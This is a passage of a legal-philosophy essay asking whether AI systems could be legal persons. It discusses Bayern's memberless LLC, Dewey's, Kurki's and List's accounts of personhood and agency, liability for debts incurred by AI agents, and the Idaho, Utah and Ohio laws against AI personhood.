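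It would not be simple to make an AI the beneficiary either. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, points out that trusts for the care of animals have existed for hundreds of years, so a beneficiary need not be a person. A trust to keep a particular AI system running might be possible on the same basis. Under the rules Maitland described, though, it would have the same weakness as the trust for horses and dogs, because nobody could take the trustees to court if they neglected the system.

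### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, an American professor of business law, has proposed another way to let software take part in legal life. It depends on the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible American form of business that runs largely on a private operating agreement. He first suggested an LLC with no members in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), as a legal form for software that does business on its own account. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

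1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She gives it an operating agreement under which it will act as a particular piece of software determines.
3. She transfers to it the equipment that the software runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The software can be simple. It might be a broker that buys and resells computing time. If a court would enforce an agreement that the company must buy whenever the price falls below five dollars, Bayern sees no reason why it should not enforce one that the company must buy whenever the program produces a certain output. The founder can also hire a lawyer in advance, with power only to defend the company if someone sues it. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, concludes that software can get "a very close surrogate" of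 basic legal personhood, meaning that it can make contracts, own property, sue and be sued.

He did not get this from Maitland, and the notes to his 2016 essay cite neither Maitland nor Gierke. He takes his definition of a legal person from Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist who classified legal relations. Under that definition, a legal person is anything to which the law can ascribe a right, duty or power, which is close to Maitland's right-and-duty-bearing unit.

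The main published objection is to the fourth step. Under the uniform act on which many states base their law, an LLC must close after ninety consecutive days without a member. Bayern treats this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written several replies to him, argues that courts would not allow the company to continue. New York, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so he thinks a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. Bayern answers that a definition is not a rule about when companies end, and that New York's rule about when they end lets an LLC survive for a time without members. He argues that if the definition permits a gap of a month, it cannot be the reason a longer gap is forbidden.

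This is a fair reply to the argument from the definition, but a court might not accept it. A judge could easily read those provisions as giving a company time to find a new member, and refuse to apply them where the founder never meant the company to have one.

Bayern's second version avoids the difficulty. The founder sets up two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both, so that each company has one member and no human is in charge of either. In a third version, the company has 1,000 scattered members, and 990 of them must agree before anyone can interfere with the software. The founder pays twenty of them to vote against every proposal. She needs only one state to permit such a scheme, because American courts generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed. Häusermann's *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*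 responded to the proposal under Swiss law, and *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, which he wrote with five others, examined it under German, Swiss and English law.

Other critics object to the result, whether or not it is lawful. Bayern quotes the law professor Lynn LoPucki's warning that human survival may depend on rejecting the premises of Bayern's argument. Bayern leaves the overall dangers for another occasion, but he acknowledges that fraud may be harder to police, because it requires human intent and the company may contain no humans. Innocent IV had a similar reason for saying that a corporation could do no wrong. Bayern also accepts that legislatures could repeal the statutes his scheme depends on.

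Even if the scheme works, the legal person is the company, not the software. Bayern says that autonomous systems are not persons under current law. By the third step the company owns the software's equipment and the rights in the software, so the system that makes all the decisions is legally part of the company's property. If the software orders computing time and the company doesn't pay, the supplier sues the company and may receive the software as part of the payment. If the operating agreement allows one program to replace another, the company keeps its property and debts after the replacement, as a town does when it changes its mayor. Unlike the parson's corporation, the company can both go on owning property when whoever runs it disappears and make contracts with the people who set it up.

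An AI that was itself a legal person would own property and owe debts in its own name. If a company it managed were closed, the AI would lose that job but keep its rights. In Bayern's case the company is the only legal person, so closing it may leave the software running with no rights.

The difference matters for legislation. Liebman (2026) analyses "nonpersonhood statutes" and their bearing on AI, animals and the environment. A statute that only barred AI systems from being legal persons would not stop Bayern's scheme, because the scheme does not require anyone to treat the system as one. To stop it, a legislature would have to change company law, for example by requiring every company to have human members with real power over what it does.

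## Does Maitland's argument for groups hold for AI systems?

Maitland wrote about groups of people, and writers on AI mostly draw on his argument indirectly. Some use Dewey's definition of a person, which he based on Maitland's phrase "right-and-duty-bearing unit". Others compare AI systems with companies and states, which they regard as older artificial agents.

### Dewey's definition and its limits

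If a person is only a unit that bears rights and duties, a legislature can make an AI system a person by giving it some, and nobody has to decide whether the system has a will. But Dewey did not think that just anything could be such a unit. He asked what difference rights and duties would make to how a thing acts, which he regarded as a question of fact. Molecules and trees would carry on exactly as before if a court gave them duties, whereas human beings and companies act differently according to the rights and duties they have.

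Suppose a law requires AI purchasing agents, programs that order goods on their own, to pay suppliers within thirty days. If a firm added the rule to its agent's instructions, the agent would pay sooner, but it would do the same if the firm added the rule for its own reasons. If the firm added nothing, the agent might carry on as before, like the tree. An agent that looked up its legal duties and changed its behaviour to meet them would have a better claim.

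Chesterman (2020) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* that a fine would influence an AI system only if its programming aimed at economic gain. He adds that fines on companies are really meant for their human managers, so a company may pass Dewey's test only because it has people in it.

Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies at the Wharton School, applied Dewey's definition to AI in *People and Persons*, a March 2026 post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. He quotes the passage that contains Maitland's phrase but does not name Maitland. Orts accepts that the law can treat many things as persons, and he would like it to do so for forests, rivers and some old trees, but he doubts that it should do so for AI. He argues that a company consists at least partly of living people, whereas AI processes what people wrote and made in the past.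 He would instead make producers and users strictly liable, as the common law does with keepers of dangerous animals, so that they pay for harm even if they were careful.

Trees have no human members either, so the lack of living people cannot be Orts's only reason. His stronger reason is about consequences, as Dewey's method requires. He thinks the technology is dangerous and that its makers and users should bear the cost until they know how to make it safe.

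Visa Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, thinks the definition is too loose. *Legal Personhood* (Kurki 2023) points out that laws against cruelty arguably give animals rights, and that American slaves could appeal against criminal convictions. But lawyers don't usually class animals or slaves as legal persons. On Kurki's view, a legal person holds a large bundle of legal positions. For example, it can own property, sue, make contracts and be held responsible for its wrongs, and nobody can own it. No single position is essential, and infants count as legal persons though they lack several. He would call anything with at least one right or duty a "legal subject", which is close to what Maitland's phrase describes.

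A law might require an AI system to carry insurance in its own name. The system would then be a right-and-duty-bearing unit, but Kurki would have little reason to call it a person if its maker could still sell it and it could own nothing else. He admits that his theory draws no sharp line between persons and non-persons, whereas the simpler definition of a person as any right-and-duty-bearing unit does. The lack of a sharp line may be useful for AI, because a legislature can consider each right and duty separately.

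### Older artificial agents

David Runciman, who had edited Maitland's essays, argues in *The Handover* (2023) that people began building artificial agents centuries ago, in the form of states and corporations, which can do far more than any individual and need never die. He had already grouped states and corporations with AI in the title of a 2017 talk, *States, corporations, thinking machines*. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers made a similar comparison in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012), where he argued that corporations fit a standard AI textbook's definition of an intelligent agent because they solve problems and decide how to reach their goals.

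This comparison does not by itself favour rights for AI. Kuipers wanted to know how to make corporations behave as responsible members of society, and someone who thinks corporations often behave irresponsibly could take their history as a warning against giving AI rights.

Christian List, who worked with Pettit on how a committee's judgments can differ from its members', makes the most exact comparison between groups and AI systems. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an intentional agent as something that represents how things are, represents how it would like them to be, and can act on both representations. A firm that cuts its prices because it expects a new rival and wants to keep its customers meets these conditions, and an automated trading system may meet them too. List concludes that group agents are "socially implemented AI systems", which run on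 people instead of electronics.

List cites neither Maitland nor Gierke, but his case for the reality of group agents resembles Maitland's remark that an unavoidable fiction is very like the truth. List argues that if we can't explain what something does without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe it is one. This test is stricter than Maitland's and excludes useful fictions such as the equator, which does nothing that we need beliefs and aims to explain.

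List argues that an agent is responsible only if it can judge right and wrong and respond to that judgement, has the information it needs, and controls its choices. Companies can meet the first condition through compliance departments and ethics committees, and List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet all three. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) extends the comparison between groups and AI systems to free will. Maitland set no such conditions, because he started from the fact that people already treated groups as debtors.

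### The people inside a company

In *From Slaves to Synths?* (January 2026), Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore who draws on Dewey, argues that comparing AI systems with companies fails. He says that corporations are made up of human beings, and their decisions can ultimately be traced to those people. AI systems are things that people have made, and even their makers may not understand why the systems act as they do. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim from the car, which owns nothing.

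This was also the main complaint in 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would pay for damage they caused. Supporters hoped to give victims somebody to claim from, and critics thought manufacturers wanted to escape blame. Dewey had noticed the same pattern in arguments about groups. Some people called trade unions real persons to make them liable, while others called groups real persons to protect them from outside control.

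List offers two replies to the point about tracing. The first is that tracing often fails for companies as well. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people, an inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran it. Yet the blame the law could assign to individuals fell far short of what had happened.

List's better reply is that people play different roles in companies and AI systems. A group's members and organisation determine what it thinks, which is why List and Pettit needed to prove that it can still be a distinct agent. Human beings design an AI system and put it into operation, but they do not determine its judgements in this sense. List compares them to parents, who help make their children what they are but do not usually answer for what those children do as adults. If he is right, the difference Chesterman describes makes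 an AI system a better candidate than a company for being a separate agent.

This reply succeeds on agency, but Chesterman's main worry is who will pay, and List largely agrees with him about that. List would give AI systems legal rights only if this served the interests of those who matter in themselves, chiefly human beings, and in 2021 he suspected that AI was still too limited for that. He would also forbid autonomous AI in high-stakes settings unless the system could bear responsibility or its legal representatives took on that responsibility, possibly backed by assets or insurance. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality.

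The people inside a group also matter to Maitland's argument, because they are among those who suffer when the law denies the group's personality, like the French singers with their damaged piano. An AI system has no members who could suffer such a loss, so unless the system itself can be wronged, only the harm to outsiders is left. List thinks a thing can matter in itself only if it is conscious or could become so. In 2021 he saw very good reasons to think that neither companies nor the AI systems of the time met this condition, though he did not rule out that later AI systems might.

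### An order for £5,000

Maitland asked who really owes the debt of Nusquamia, an imaginary state whose debt is hard to restate as the debts of its citizens. Asking the same question about a purchase by an AI system helps show what outsiders might lose. Suppose a furniture company uses an AI agent to buy timber. While the staff are asleep, the agent compares several sawmills, bargains with one and orders £5,000 worth of oak, which the sawmill delivers but nobody pays for.

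The sawmill will send its demand to the furniture company, even though we naturally say that the AI agent bought the oak. "The agent owes £5,000" can be restated as "the company owes £5,000" without losing any meaning. The law already works this way. Chesterman notes that America's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and similar laws uphold contracts made through electronic agents without treating the agents as persons. He compares an algorithm's error to a slip of the pen, which binds the writer.

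The company is itself a group, so asking which human beings owe the £5,000 raises Maitland's original problem again. If the company has three shareholders, four persons can own timber and owe money (the three shareholders and the company itself), and the agent is not one of them.

Now suppose the agent misreads a stock list and orders £50,000 worth of stock. The furniture company may say that it never authorised the order, or blame the firm that supplied the agent. The two firms will argue over which of them should bear the loss, and neither is likely to suggest that the agent should. Something similar happened in *Garcia v. Character AI*, a Florida lawsuit over harm from a chatbot's words. According to Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, the complaint blamed the company behind the chatbot, and the company's motion to dismiss implied that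 the user was responsible.

Maitland's argument would favour the AI system only if people still believed that it owed them something after considering everyone else who might owe it. Even Bayern's memberless company is not such a case, because the company, rather than the AI system, would owe the money.

If a case did arise, someone would have to say what the debtor was. "The AI" could mean the model, the trained program that a provider may run for thousands of customers at once. It could mean a running copy of the model, which does one job and stops. Or it could mean the deployed service, the purchasing system that the furniture company set up, including its instructions, records and access to a bank account.

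Suppose the sawmill sells its timber through another agent that runs on the same model. If the model is the debtor, it is on both sides of the bargain, like the parson who tried to lease the glebe to himself. It would also owe the debts of every other customer who used it. If the debtor is instead a running copy, it is distinct from the sawmill's copy, but it may have stopped running before the invoice arrives. Several copies may also have shared the work, with one comparing prices, another bargaining and a third placing the order.

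The deployed service is a better candidate, because it can keep its name and records when the company replaces the model. It most resembles a lasting debtor, but it is also the hardest candidate to separate from the company, because the company's account, instructions and contracts hold it together.

### Creating a person or recognising one

Alexander and colleagues, two lawyers and a philosopher, compare three legal statuses for AI systems and recommend one, though they do not settle which systems or running copies might qualify as persons. The law could go on treating AI systems as objects. It could create a fictional person connected with an AI system, much as it creates a company. Or it could recognise the system itself as a non-fictional person by giving it a "legal identity", the status that human beings normally receive when the state registers their birth.

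They recommend that current systems, including large language models, remain objects. For a small class of future systems with sufficiently human-like abilities, they tentatively favour legal identity. They argue from the coherence of the law and do not assume that such systems would be conscious or have welfare. They ask what courts would do when people try to marry their companion robots, leave them money or set them free, since nobody can do these things with an object.

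Fictional personhood would solve some of these problems, but they judge that it would create others and would not last. The law can dissolve a fictional person when policy changes, and a fictional person needs existing people to act for it. It would also be separate from the AI system, just as the legal person that some countries have created for a river is an organisation of people with duties towards the river. Legal identity, by contrast, brings rights that a state may not withdraw at will, such as due process and freedom from slavery.

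Gierke also distinguished between creating a person and recognising one, but he put organised groups among the persons that the law recognises. Alexander and colleagues, who cite Dewey on the old debate, put companies among those that the law creates, but would have it recognise some machines. Like Maitland, they expect trouble when the law refuses to recognise what people treat as a person. But Maitland could point to clubs and trade unions that people already dealt with as single parties, while robots that people marry and leave money to are still a forecast.

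### Laws against AI personhood

Some American legislators have tried to rule out AI personhood in advance. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) proposed that AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" should not be "granted personhood", and the same rule remains in the 2026 text of the Idaho Statutes' *Personhood Status*.

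Utah followed with *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Legislature, 2024), which took effect on 1 May 2024 and bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. An Ohio bill would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and forbidding them to marry, lead a business, own property or bear liability (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). Hearings began in October 2025, and the bill was still in committee in April 2026 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*).

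The wording of Idaho's and Utah's laws matters to the dispute between Gierke and the concession theory. Idaho's law forbids only granting personhood, as if a person could not come into being otherwise. A follower of Gierke might reply that a real person needs no grant. That reply would not work against Utah's law, which also forbids recognizing personhood and applies to courts as well as the legislature.

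In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings cases on behalf of animals, challenges the Utah law as vague and unconstitutional. It objects that the legislature is dictating legal conclusions to judges and preventing the common law from developing, and it quotes the law's author as saying that the purpose was to "define personhood as a human being". Yet Utah's list of excluded things does not mention corporations, and Idaho's statute expressly preserves the status of those already recognised. As Maitland would have expected, even legislators who wanted to keep personhood for human beings did not try to abolish the personhood of groups.

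Maitland's claim that a lawgiver cannot safely deny personhood to something that common morality treats as a person does not yet count against these laws. It would do so only if people generally regarded AI systems as owing and being owed things, and if denying them personhood hurt somebody. The sawmill's demand and the arguments in *Garcia* suggest that, at least where money is at stake, people look to a company or a human being instead. In France the denial hurt the choral society's landlord, who had no single tenant to pursue, but in Utah the sawmill can sue the furniture company.

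Under Ohio's bill, an AI system could not be liable, and liability would fall on users instead. This may sometimes be unfair to a user who could not have known about a fault in the system, but it gives the injured person somebody to sue. The bill would cause the kind of harm Maitland described if an AI system did business with no user, owner or company behind it, because a supplier who had dealt with the system in good faith would have no debtor.
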